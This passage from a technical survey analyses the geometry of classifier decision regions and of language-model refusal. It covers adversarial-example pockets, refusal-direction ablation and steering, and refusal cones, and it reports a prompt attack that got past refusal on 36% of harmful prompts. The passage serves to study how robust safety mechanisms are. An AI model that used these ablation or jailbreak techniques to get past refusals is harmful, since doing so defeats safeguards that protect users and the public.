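The left side is the chance that the cube is cut off, and the right side is the chance that none of its neighbours links it to the cluster. When pd is large, the chance of being cut off is about e^(−pd). With p = 0.01 and d = 3,072, the number of dimensions in a CIFAR image, this chance is around 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Vrabel and colleagues acknowledge that the third step is unrealistic, and both versions of the paper leave the statement as a conjecture. They expect the similarity between nearby cubes to make paths more likely, but in general it doesn't have to. In the region |h₁| > 1 from the earlier example, nearby cubes almost always agree, yet the region has two pieces in any number of dimensions because only one coordinate matters. A random network is unlikely to ignore nearly all its input directions, but training could teach one to do so. Even a proof of the conjecture would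 therefore not settle what happens in trained networks.

They also tested an untrained network, using synthetic inputs that it assigned to the same class with high confidence. After two rounds of repair, the path had four segments and a loss below 0.001 throughout. This fits the conjecture, but it is one example in one small network.

### Filling loops

Swaminathan and Akgün went from paths to surfaces, to test whether regions are simply connected. For each test they took four images with the same predicted label and joined them in a loop, using the algorithm of Fawzi and colleagues. They then tried to fill the loop as follows:

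1. Stretch a first surface across the loop by blending the four images in varying proportions.
2. Check the labels on a grid of points. If any are wrong, divide the patch into four smaller ones.
3. If a new corner inside the surface has the wrong label, move it slightly until the label is right. The original loop stays fixed.
4. Accept a patch if its whole grid has the right label, or if its four corners do and are all within a distance τ of one another.

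If some patches still failed after 14 levels of division, the loop counted as unresolved. τ was usually half a grey level per pixel, with colour values running from 0 to 255.

The researchers tested 6,000 loops, one for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels in each of six classifiers, and filled them all. No loop needed more than 10 levels. The last two classifiers in the table are vision transformers, which use attention and residual addition much as language models do.

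| Classifier | Filled without dividing the surface | Mean number of patches | Median minutes per loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15.9% | 15,644 | 24.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.5% | 24,248 | 35.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 8.4% | 21,188 | 21.8 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 38.6% | 5,198 | 13.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 27.9% | 6,799 | 31.5 |
| Swin-T | 41.5% | 4,462 | 14.3 |

How much a surface needs dividing is not a good measure of how complicated a region is. For about one class in five in ConvNeXt-Tiny and Swin-T, joining the same four images in a different order changed whether the surface needed dividing at all.

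On CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs with 100 classes, the researchers filled all 2,000 loops in two trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in two randomly initialised ones. One of the random networks originally gave all 10,000 test images the same label, so they subtracted each class's average score to get a usable variety of labels. This changed the decision regions, so training may not explain the whole difference. Each loop in the random networks also started from four completed paths, so high dimension may make paths easy to find without making loops easy to fill.

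A test that always succeeds is hard to interpret, so Swaminathan and Akgün also built an artificial region with a known hole, shaped like a ring in two coordinates and unrestricted in the other 3,070. The method correctly failed to fill a loop around the hole when the hole's radius was τ or more. When the radius was τ/2 or less, the method missed the hole and wrongly accepted a surface filling the loop.

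A hole of radius τ is larger than it sounds. An ImageNet image contains 150,528 numbers, and changing each by half a grey level covers the same distance as changing just one by about 194 levels, if we ignore the researchers' weighting of the colour channels. Patches accepted for being small can also contain errors. When the researchers checked two finished Swin-T surfaces at 8,450 points, six points on one surface had the wrong label, and all six were inside such patches.

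### What these searches can miss

A thin wall between two pieces of a region could fall between the checked points. The path-finding algorithm keeps revising a path until its sampled points pass, so it has several chances to miss such a wall.

A bound on how fast the classifier's scores change would close this loophole. Let m(x) be the score of the desired label minus the best competing score, and suppose m changes by at most K per unit of distance. If neighbouring samples x and y both have the right label and

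|x − y| < (m(x) + m(y)) / K

then every point between them has the right label too. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary use the same kind of bound to decide how finely to sample a line. For large networks, though, the bounds on K that are easy to compute are usually too loose to be practical.

Sampling is unnecessary for networks made of piecewise-linear steps such as ReLU. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives an algorithm that follows a line segment through a network and finds every point where the network switches from one linear formula to another. It often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units. The algorithm could certify exactly whether each straight segment of a path stays inside a decision region, but it doesn't apply to standard transformers because softmax and normalisation are not piecewise linear. *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial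 Structure of the Linear Regions* (Masden, 2022) computes the exact topology of a ReLU network's whole decision boundary, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so it is feasible for only a handful of them.

A failed search doesn't show that a region is disconnected. If a region is shaped like a long, narrow U with one image at the tip of each arm, the midpoint between them lies in the gap outside the region, so the algorithm moves it to the nearest arm. The next segment still has to cross the gap, and the algorithm never reaches the bend that connects the arms. Its success on real classifiers therefore suggests that their regions are both connected and fairly easy to cross.

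The searches also test few pairs compared with the number of images in a class. If an isolated island held 0.1% of each class's images, 1,000 random pairs would all miss it about 14% of the time, rising to about 82% if it held 0.01%. Missing a small island matters for jailbreaks because attackers look for rare exceptions.

The paths can also pass through images that are not natural. A camera would rarely produce a blend of two photographs, and Swaminathan and Akgün allow intermediate points outside the valid range of pixel values. Their results and those of Fawzi and colleagues therefore concern the whole input space. The natural images within a connected region could still fall into separate groups, as with the curve y = sin x.

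A simply connected region can still enclose a pocket, as the shell described earlier does, so filling loops doesn't rule pockets out. The filling method would also tend to hide a pocket, because it moves any corner that lands in one back into the region. The hole in the artificial test was not a pocket, because it extended without end in 3,070 directions. Detecting a pocket in d dimensions by filling would require surrounding it with a closed surface of d − 1 dimensions, and even with two grid points per dimension, that surface would need 2^(d−1) points.

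Searching for pockets is much easier when starting from a point that might be inside one. A path from a jailbreak's activation to one where the model answers a harmless request, with no refusals along the way, would show that the jailbreak is not in a pocket. Fawzi and colleagues did the equivalent for image classifiers by building paths from photographs to adversarial examples.

### Applying the method to language-model activations

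Vrabel and colleagues note that their approach needs continuous inputs, so it would have to be changed for models that read tokens. Activations are continuous, so an experimenter could search for a path between the activations of two refused prompts at the same layer and position. The search would have to differ from the image version in several ways.

The context has to stay fixed, because changing it gradually along with the activation would test a different, larger space. Two prompts usually differ at many tokens, so the second prompt's activation may not cause refusal when placed in the first prompt. The experimenter would have to check that it does before starting. If it doesn't, the second endpoint lies outside the refusal region being tested.

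The experimenter also needs a reliable label. An image classifier gives its label in one pass, while a language model writes its reply one token at a time. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that, in a multilingual model, adding a harmfulness direction once, at layer 10, made a refusal token more likely at that layer, but the effect faded within about two layers and was gone at the output. Adding the same direction again for every generated token brought refusals back. A single substitution and a repeated one can therefore define different refusal regions, and a path that stays inside one region may leave the other.

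Labelling whole replies would be slow, because checking 10,000 points along one path, with 50 tokens per reply, would mean generating half a million tokens. The experimenter could instead use the probability of refusal openers to guide repairs, then generate full replies to check the finished path.

Gradient-based search for a path should be possible, since *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) used gradient-based search to find sets of directions that control refusal. According to the same paper, large enough vectors make the model degenerate, so the search should limit the length of the activations and check that replies remain coherent. It should also record how far the path is from activations that prompts produce.

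Finally, the search needs a control like the artificial ring. The experimenter could mark a slab of activation space between the endpoints as off limits, regardless of how the model behaves there, and run the same search. If the search still reported a path, the slab would be too thin for it to detect. Repeating this with thicker slabs would show how thick a region of compliance must be for the search to detect it.

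## Whether adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets

Attackers can turn almost any image into an adversarial example by changing it slightly, yet random changes of the same size rarely cause an error. Most later work supports the view that errors form large regions that pass close to the data. An early explanation was that they lie in tiny pockets scattered through the input space. If pockets of compliance were scattered through the refusal region in the same way, a search for paths between refused activations could easily miss them.

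"Pocket" has a looser meaning in this literature than in the earlier definition. It means any small, isolated piece of the error set, which is the set of inputs a classifier gets wrong.

### The original pocket picture

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label. They succeeded with every image they tried. One network, with two hidden layers of 200 units, classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Changes averaging 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every digit. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 made it misclassify only 4.3% of digits.

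"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) suggests that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds. It compares them to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number, although a randomly drawn real number is almost never rational.

The comparison with rational numbers can't be exact, because decision regions are open. A correctly classified image therefore has a small ball around it that contains no errors, whereas every interval around an irrational number contains rationals. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, also object that although one can define a classifier that errs only on rational numbers, it is unclear why training would produce anything so strange.

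Szegedy and colleagues' own results are also evidence against randomly scattered pockets. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of MNIST, made adversarial examples for one, and enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel. The other network misclassified 43% of these examples, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size. Pockets that arose by accident in one network would be unlikely to appear in the same places in the other.

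### Linear classifiers need no pockets

A linear classifier has a flat boundary, so the region on each side is convex. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, show that it can still have adversarial examples everywhere. Suppose its score is w·x, where x has n pixels and the weights in w have average size m. Raise each pixel by ε where its weight is positive and lower it by ε where its weight is negative. The score then changes by

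ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

If we choose the signs at random instead, most of the contributions cancel. With weights of roughly equal size, the score typically changes by only about εm√n. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, choosing the signs deliberately therefore changes the score about 28 times as much as choosing them at random. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this kind of deliberate change on a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

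For a neural network, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" chooses the direction of the change using the gradient instead of the weights. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to each pixel. One step in that direction fooled a multilayer network on 89.4% of MNIST digits. As one digit was moved steadily further in the chosen direction, the wrong labels persisted over long stretches. The paper concludes that adversarial examples lie in "contiguous regions", not "fine pockets".

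The network isn't linear near each image, though. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* finds that lines from images towards their adversarial versions cross many of the network's linear pieces, typically more than lines in random directions do. This contradicts the mechanism that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, but it doesn't show that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets, because a boundary can have many small bends and still be roughly flat overall.

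### A set that is rare but close to almost everything

A simple example shows how errors can be rare, hard to hit by chance and close to nearly every input, all without pockets. Draw a point x from the standard Gaussian distribution in 4,096 dimensions, so that each coordinate is independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the error set be the half-space

E = { x : x₁ > 3.09 }

E has probability 0.001 and is convex, so it is a single piece. A typical point has length √4,096 = 64, but its first coordinate is usually close to zero, so it lies only about 3.1 from E. An attacker who knows the right direction can reach E with a step about 5% of the point's length.

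A step of length s in a random direction changes x₁ by about s/64, so the step would need to have a length of about 198 to change x₁ by 3.09. If we start at x₁ = 0 and take a random step of length 6.2, twice the distance to E, the chance of landing in E is less than one in 10²⁰⁰.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends this to error sets of any shape. Let γ(A) be the probability of a set A under the standard Gaussian distribution, and let Aᵣ be all points within distance r of A. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a single standard normal variable is below t. If γ(A) = Φ(a), then

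γ(Aᵣ) ≥ Φ(a + r)

The bound is exact when the error set is a half-space. Since 0.001 = Φ(−3.09), at least half of all points lie within 3.09 of any error set with probability 0.001, and at least 99% lie within 5.42. By comparison, two random points in this space are about 90 apart.

Errors are therefore farthest from typical points when they fill a half-space, which is a single connected region. Even then, they are rare but nearby, so finding rare errors near typical points is not evidence that they lie in isolated pockets.

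It isn't evidence against pockets either. If the error set is instead all points whose first coordinate is within 0.0005 of a whole number, it also has a probability of about 0.001, but it consists of infinitely many thin, separate slabs. Every point is within half a unit of a slab, and the typical distance is about a quarter of a unit, far below the half-space's 3.09. This suggests testing whether the errors are much closer than a half-space with the same probability would be. If they are, they may be fragmented.

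### Trained networks compared with the half-space

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each image and measured the error rate μ on the noisy copies. By the isoperimetric inequality, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), which is the median distance when the errors fill a half-space. In five image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, the distances they found were close to this limit.

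In one ImageNet example, a classifier labeled a photograph of a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time when noise with σ = 0.08 was added. If the errors filled a half-space, that rate would put its boundary 0.246 from the original photograph. An attack found an image labeled "poodle" at a distance of 0.189, while the typical noisy copy was about 31 away. In a two-dimensional slice through the photograph, the error from noise and the error from the attack lay in one connected region. They are also connected in the full space, because any path in the slice is a path in that space.

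An attack that was free to choose any wrong label found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024, so we can't infer the distance to the nearest error of any kind from the poodle region's regular shape. The measured distances are also only upper limits, because an attack can miss the nearest error. If it missed very small pockets, the true distances would be shorter, and the match with the half-space would be partly due to which errors the search can find. The results are good evidence against pockets large enough for the attack to find, but weaker evidence against smaller ones.

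*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, used a task with known geometry. Networks had to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but an attack that stayed on the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

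"Adversarial Spheres" proves an isoperimetric bound on the average distance from a point on a sphere to the nearest misclassified point. This distance is greatest when the errors form a cap around one pole. For a fixed error rate, that maximum shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of dimensions n grows. Three kinds of network had average distances close to this maximum. In a slice through two directions found by attacks, the first network misclassified an entire circle of the outer sphere, even though its overall error rate was too low to measure.

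One of the networks is simple enough for us to work out the shape of its error set. In suitably rotated coordinates zᵢ, its boundary is the ellipsoid α₁z₁² + … + αₙzₙ² = 1. On the inner sphere the squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so the errors there are the points where

(α₁ − 1)z₁² + … + (αₙ − 1)zₙ² > 0

If only one αᵢ is greater than 1, the misclassified points on the inner sphere form two separate caps at opposite poles. If two or more are, the errors form a connected set. From any error, we can shrink the coordinates whose αᵢ is at most 1, rescaling the vector to keep it on the sphere. The sum stays positive, so every point on this path is also an error. The path ends on a lower-dimensional sphere that is connected and consists entirely of errors. When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a million examples, most of its 500 coefficients were wrong, so more than one was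 very probably above 1. The errors on the inner sphere therefore almost certainly formed a single piece, although random tests found no errors.

The comparison with a half-space is harder to interpret for real images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a half-space that contained 1% of the digits and whose average distance from the digits was 6.59. A standard network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so geometry alone didn't force its errors to be so close. By the slab test, this could be a sign of fragmentation. But a flat boundary can also come very close if it cuts across a direction in which digits hardly vary. One such half-space contained 0.01% of the digits, and its average distance was 0.084. For data that spread unevenly, the comparison is only informative if it accounts for the spread in each direction.

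### Counting adversarial directions

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, looked for perpendicular directions that lead from the same image to errors. With changes of length up to 5, they found an average of 44 such directions per digit image for a fully connected MNIST network, and about 25 of these also fooled a second network. Random changes of length 5 within the space that the directions spanned fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. These rates would be hard to explain if the errors lay in small, scattered pockets.

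Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, gave weaker results. They had about 15 directions on average, two of which transferred. Random changes within the space those directions spanned succeeded 80% and 63% of the time.

The error set contains small balls, so it has as many dimensions as the input, not 44. The count of 44 directions depends mostly on how far the attack can go past the boundary. If a flat boundary is at distance δ and the attacker can move a distance ε, a lemma by Tramèr and colleagues implies that at most (ε/δ)² mutually perpendicular directions reach it. With ε = 5, a count of 44 corresponds to a boundary about 0.75 away. In the Gaussian example, steps of length 64 would allow about 429 directions, although E has all 4,096 dimensions.

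A more recent dimension estimate has a similar limitation. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*) start from random noise and adjust it until a classifier is more than 90% confident in a chosen class, then estimate how many directions the resulting images vary in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had lower-dimensional classes, though even the most robust had about 250 dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with so many dimensions fills most of the space and therefore passes close to every image.

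This explains closeness without pockets, but it doesn't test whether the region is connected. The half-space E and the infinitely many slabs would both score close to 4,096 on the same measure. The method also starts from noise that varies in every direction, so if each search needs only a small adjustment, the final images will vary in nearly every direction too, whatever the region's shape.

### Errors just off the data

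Another explanation is that natural images lie on a thin surface and networks make mistakes just off it, where they had no training examples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, emphasise codimension, the number of dimensions in the space minus the number in the surface. They trained networks to separate two concentric circles and found that attacks became easier as they added dimensions in which the data didn't vary.

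They also measured the angle between each adversarial change and the directions perpendicular to the data. For comparison, the last column of this table gives the share expected for random directions.

| Codimension | Adversarial changes within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

The attacks clearly tend to move away from the data when the codimension is low. At high codimension, nearly every direction leads away from the data, so the measured angles provide little information about the network.

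A classifier's errors away from the data don't have to lie in isolated pockets. Suppose all examples of one class lie at (1, 0), all examples of the other lie at (−1, 0), and a classifier checks whether x₁ + 10x₂ is positive. It classifies every example correctly, but its boundary is tilted so far that it passes within 0.1 of each one. The regions it assigns to the two classes are half-planes, so neither contains an isolated pocket.

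*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) describes a more elaborate example, a network trained on a flat sheet in three dimensions with red and blue examples arranged like a chessboard. It depicts the learned boundary as a topographic map. If the boundary has a single height above or below each point of the sheet, the space on each side of it is one connected region. But on the sheet itself, each colour occupies many separate patches. As with the curve y = sin x, whether each colour's region is connected depends on whether paths may leave the natural data.

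Errors can also lie on the data surface, as Gilmer and colleagues found with their spheres. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attribute that result to having too few samples to cover such a high-dimensional surface. When they sampled their own circles densely, adversarial examples still appeared off the circles.

### How much high dimension explains

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the high-dimensional explanation by shrinking the same images to different resolutions. The isoperimetric argument and related theorems assume that the data are fairly spread out. But as resolution increased, each class occupied an exponentially smaller share of the space, so these theorems stopped giving useful guarantees, even though attacks became easier.

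Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data's geometry or the networks' design is responsible. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. The half-space example still answers the argument for pockets, since it shows that adversarial examples don't require them, but it doesn't explain why trained networks' boundaries lie where they do.

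Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that forcing a particular wrong label took only slightly larger changes than forcing whichever wrong label was easiest, and that the difference shrank at higher resolution. The region for almost any class therefore seems to pass near most images. This fits the earlier evidence of long arms and of paths from photographs to adversarial examples, but it could also be true if each region consisted of many separate pieces.

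### What carries over to language models

The isoperimetric argument can apply to activations because they are continuous. Suppose that a model's harmful activations followed a standard Gaussian distribution and that the model failed to refuse 0.1% of them. At least half of the harmful activations would then lie within a distance of 3.09 of the unrefused region, regardless of how many separate pieces that region had. If the activations spread unevenly, this distance becomes 3.09 times the standard deviation in the direction of greatest spread. With a standard deviation of 50, it would be about 155, which might not be close. Real activations may also depart from a Gaussian as badly as real images depart from the theorems' assumptions.

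An attacker who can only send prompts can't take an arbitrary small step in activation space. The natural measure of distance between prompts is the number of tokens changed, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that similar concentration results hold for spaces built from many independent parts. For prompts of n independently chosen tokens, a standard result called McDiarmid's inequality gives a limit. If a share μ of the prompts gets past refusal, the average number of token changes needed to reach one is at most

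√(n ln(1/μ) / 2)

With μ = 0.001, this is 59 changes for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 19 for a prompt of 100. Changing 19 tokens in 100 is not a small change, and it could easily turn a harmful request into a harmless one or into nonsense. Tokens in real prompts are also far from independent. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a jailbreak lies close to a given harmful request.

Gibberish text can be useful to an attacker. Salvatore and colleagues expect that, for any given next token, exponentially many gibberish sequences make a language model likely to produce it. They leave this for future work, and confirming it wouldn't show whether the resulting activations form one region or many.

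A jailbreak can rewrite the whole prompt as long as it still asks for the same harmful content, whereas an image attack is limited to small changes so that the picture still shows the same thing. The jailbreak's activation may therefore be far from that of the plain request, deep inside a broad compliance region rather than in an isolated pocket.

An experimenter could repeat Ford and colleagues' comparison on activations by adding Gaussian noise to a refused activation, measuring how often the model complies, and using a gradient-based search to find the nearest compliant activation. If that activation were much closer than the boundary of a half-space with the same compliance rate, the compliance region might be fragmented or sharply curved. Searching for paths between the compliant points could help distinguish the two.

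## What adding and removing refusal directions shows

Adding a particular vector to a chat model's activations can make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing the activations' component along that vector can make it answer harmful ones. The simplest shape that would explain both effects is a refusal region R with a flat boundary, which would be convex and therefore connected. But a disconnected region could also produce them. To tell the two apart, experimenters would have to add the vector to activations that already cause refusal and see whether the refusals persist.

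### The two edits

To find such a vector, run the model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, and record the activation at a chosen layer and token position each time. The difference-in-means direction is

r = (average activation for harmful instructions) − (average activation for harmless instructions)

Let r̂ be r divided by its own length, and call r̂·h the refusal coordinate of an activation h. The two edits are then

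- addition: h′ = h + t r̂, where t is the strength
- ablation: h′ = h − (r̂·h) r̂, which sets the refusal coordinate to zero and changes nothing else.

Arditi and colleagues tried this on 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In every model, they found a single direction that suppressed refusal of harmful requests when ablated and caused refusal of harmless ones when added. They chose it from many candidates taken from different layers and template tokens. A candidate qualified only if adding it on harmless prompts pushed the mean log-odds of refusal above zero. Since this guaranteed some success on the prompts used for selection, the better evidence is that the edits also worked on new prompts.

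Neither edit tests R exactly as defined earlier, because R is defined for one token's activation at one layer. Arditi and colleagues add r at one layer but to every token, which moves along a straight line in the larger space of all the tokens' activations combined. We can define a refusal region in that space too, but its shape may differ from R's.

The ablation removes the refusal direction r at every layer and token, which amounts to running a different network. If the edited network answers a request, this doesn't show that any particular activation lies outside the original network's refusal region.

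The direction r may also mix refusal with harmfulness, because the harmful prompts are mostly the ones the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal and harmfulness are separable.

### The half-space model

The flat-boundary hypothesis is that, for some threshold c,

R = { h : r̂·h > c }

Under this half-space model, adding the refusal direction causes refusal once t exceeds c − r̂·h. Ablating the direction at that layer sets the refusal coordinate to zero, so it stops refusal only if c is at least zero.

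In general, c need not be positive. Suppose the average refusal coordinate is 20 for harmless prompts and 40 for harmful ones, with a threshold of 30. Ablation sets every prompt's coordinate to zero, where the model complies. If all three numbers were 60 lower, at −40, −20 and −30, the difference between the averages would be the same, and so would r, but ablation would move every prompt into the refusal region.

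Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, correct this by measuring from the harmless average, μ, instead of from zero. Their edit is

h′ = h − (r̂·h) r̂ + (r̂·μ) r̂ + αr

With α = 0, every activation gets the refusal coordinate of the average harmless prompt. With α = 1, it gets that of the average harmful prompt. (An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and here the constant comes from μ.)

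Of the ten models tested, the correction mattered most for Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Plain ablation made it produce nonsense, while the corrected edit with α = 0 gave coherent answers. Some vectors therefore lead to neither refusal nor compliance, so the activation space can't consist only of a half-space of refusal with compliance everywhere else.

The corrected edit also tests whether the boundary is flat. It gives every prompt the same refusal coordinate, so if R is a half-space facing along r̂, the model should refuse harmful and harmless prompts equally often. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Marshall and colleagues found that the two refusal rates nearly matched at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5 but differed more in between. Other coordinates must therefore affect refusal in that middle range, so the boundary is probably tilted or uneven. Some of the other models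 were hard to control with any of the methods.

### A disconnected region that passes both tests

In the earlier example, the region R = { h : |h₁| > 1 } has two pieces. Suppose harmless activations have h₁ near 0, while 90% of harmful activations have h₁ = 2 and the other 10% have h₁ = −2. If the two averages differ only in this coordinate, r points towards positive h₁ and has length 1.6.

Adding twice the refusal direction (2r̂) to a harmless activation makes the model refuse. Ablating r̂ sets h₁, the activation's component along that direction, to zero, so the model answers every harmful request. A single direction can therefore turn refusal on or off even though the refusal region R is disconnected.

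An experimenter could find the second piece by adding r̂ to the refused activations at h₁ = −2. The model would start to comply at a strength of 1 and refuse again just above 3. An experimenter who added r only to harmless prompts would never see this.

### Cones of refusal directions

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* presents a method that finds refusal directions without averaging activations. It starts with a random vector, keeps the model's weights fixed, and uses gradient descent to adjust the vector. The method penalises the vector in three cases:

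- the model still refuses harmful requests after ablation of the vector
- the model still answers harmless requests after addition of the vector at one layer
- ablation of the vector changes the model's replies to harmless requests.

To search for many directions at once, the researchers optimise N perpendicular unit vectors, b₁ to b_N. These define a cone, the set of all combinations

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N

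in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. At each step, they apply the same penalties to the N vectors and to random directions inside the cone. They then adjust the N vectors and make them perpendicular again.

The researchers tested models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, ablating 256 directions sampled at random from each cone. They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model, although the weakest directions became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones. Adding a direction to cause refusal generally worked in more dimensions than ablating one to suppress it.

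These cones don't immediately rule out a half-space. If n is the unit vector perpendicular to a flat boundary, adding any direction with a positive component along n will eventually cause refusal. But mutually perpendicular vectors can't all point closely along n, because the squares of their cosines with n add up to at most 1. With five vectors, at least one has a cosine of 0.45 or less, so reaching the boundary along it takes at least 2.2 times the strength needed along n. This would explain why the weakest directions get worse as the cone gains dimensions.

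The ablation results are harder to reconcile with a half-space. Suppose an activation differs from the harmless average only along n, and five perpendicular directions each have a cosine of about 0.45 with n. Ablating one of them, measured from the harmless average, removes only about a fifth of the difference along n. Single directions still work, perhaps because the ablation is repeated at every layer. The researchers found that ablating one of two perpendicular directions also made later activations align less with the other.

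They therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one does not change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction at any layer considered. The researchers found several such directions that suppressed refusal better than random vectors, though each new one tended to be weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more together worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction.

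Attacks can also target these directions through the prompt. When an optimiser added text to harmful prompts to make the activations align less with one independent direction, the model answered 36% of them.

### What a cone says about the refusal region

A cone of effective directions contains displacements rather than positions in activation space, so it is not the refusal region R. The cone is also convex by construction, because the method only considers combinations with no negative coefficients. Its convexity therefore doesn't show that R is convex.

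The researchers want refusal to become steadily more likely as the strength increases, but the search doesn't enforce this because the penalty for addition uses a single fixed strength.

A cone shows at most that R contains a connected patch for each prompt. If h is the activation from a harmless prompt and h + tv causes refusal for every unit vector v in the cone at a fixed t, these points form one curved patch. The patches for different prompts may still be disconnected from one another.

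The number of independent directions doesn't tell us how many pieces R has either. Let

R = { h : h₁ > 1 or h₂ > 1 }

At (2, 2), ablating either coordinate alone does not stop the model from refusing, but ablating both does. R is still connected, because its two parts overlap where both coordinates exceed 1. In the earlier two-piece example, ablating a single direction stops every refusal.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

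Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of eleven categories of requests, including help with crime, requests that treat the model as a person, incomplete questions, and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

In Gemma 2 9B, two of these directions typically had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6, an angle of about 53 to 66 degrees. Some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions from different samples of the same category typically had cosines of 0.95 or more, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences.

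A cosine near 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that two categories have anything in common beyond being different from the benign prompts. Ten of the eleven directions use the same pool of benign prompts, so those ten start from roughly the same average. If that average and the category averages were all equally far apart, any two category averages would form an equilateral triangle with it, and their directions would have a cosine of exactly 0.5.

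Steering provides the stronger evidence for a shared mechanism. In Gemma, a large enough push along any of the eleven directions made the model refuse nearly all prompts, harmful and benign. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control that mostly changes how often the model refuses, while the choice of direction affects how it refuses. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person led to refusals that cited the model's own limits, while the crime direction mostly led to refusals that cited harm. There were exceptions, such as the direction from incomplete questions in Qwen 7B, which produced refusals on only 50% of harmful prompts.

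Ablation gave less uniform results. This table shows the share of refused harmful prompts that the model stopped refusing. The last column is for a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories.

| Model | Single-category directions | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% to 14% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14% to 39% | 70% |
| Qwen 7B | 1% to 74% | 87% |

A half-space could also produce this pattern. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a shared vector s and a vector of its own, and all these vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.5. Suppose also that the benign average is at zero, each category's activations are at the end of its direction vector, and the model refuses when the coordinate along s exceeds 0.3.

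Adding any category's direction raises this coordinate by the same amount, so every direction causes refusal. Ablating one category's direction from another category's activation lowers the coordinate only from 1 to 0.5, so the model still refuses. Ablating the average of the eleven directions lowers it to 0, and the model complies. Explaining these results therefore doesn't require a separate refusal region for each category.

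The mixed direction was also computed with a differently selected set of benign prompts, so the mixture may not explain the whole improvement. For harmful requests, the general safety direction stopped only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals in this test, but elsewhere in the paper Joad and colleagues report that ablating a safety-derived direction suppresses safety refusals. The outcome seems to depend heavily on which prompts researchers use to compute the direction and to test it.

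The different styles of refusal could still lie in separate pieces of R. To check, an experimenter could start from one harmless activation h and push it along two categories' directions, v₁ and v₂, until each push causes refusal. The path between the two results consists of the points

h + t((1 − s)v₁ + sv₂), with s running from 0 to 1.

Both ends come from the same prompt, so the context doesn't change. The cone experiments suggest that such blends often cause refusal.

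### Steering dimensionality

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) asked how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that lets an experimenter both cause and suppress a behaviour, beyond which extra dimensions help little. They tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent.

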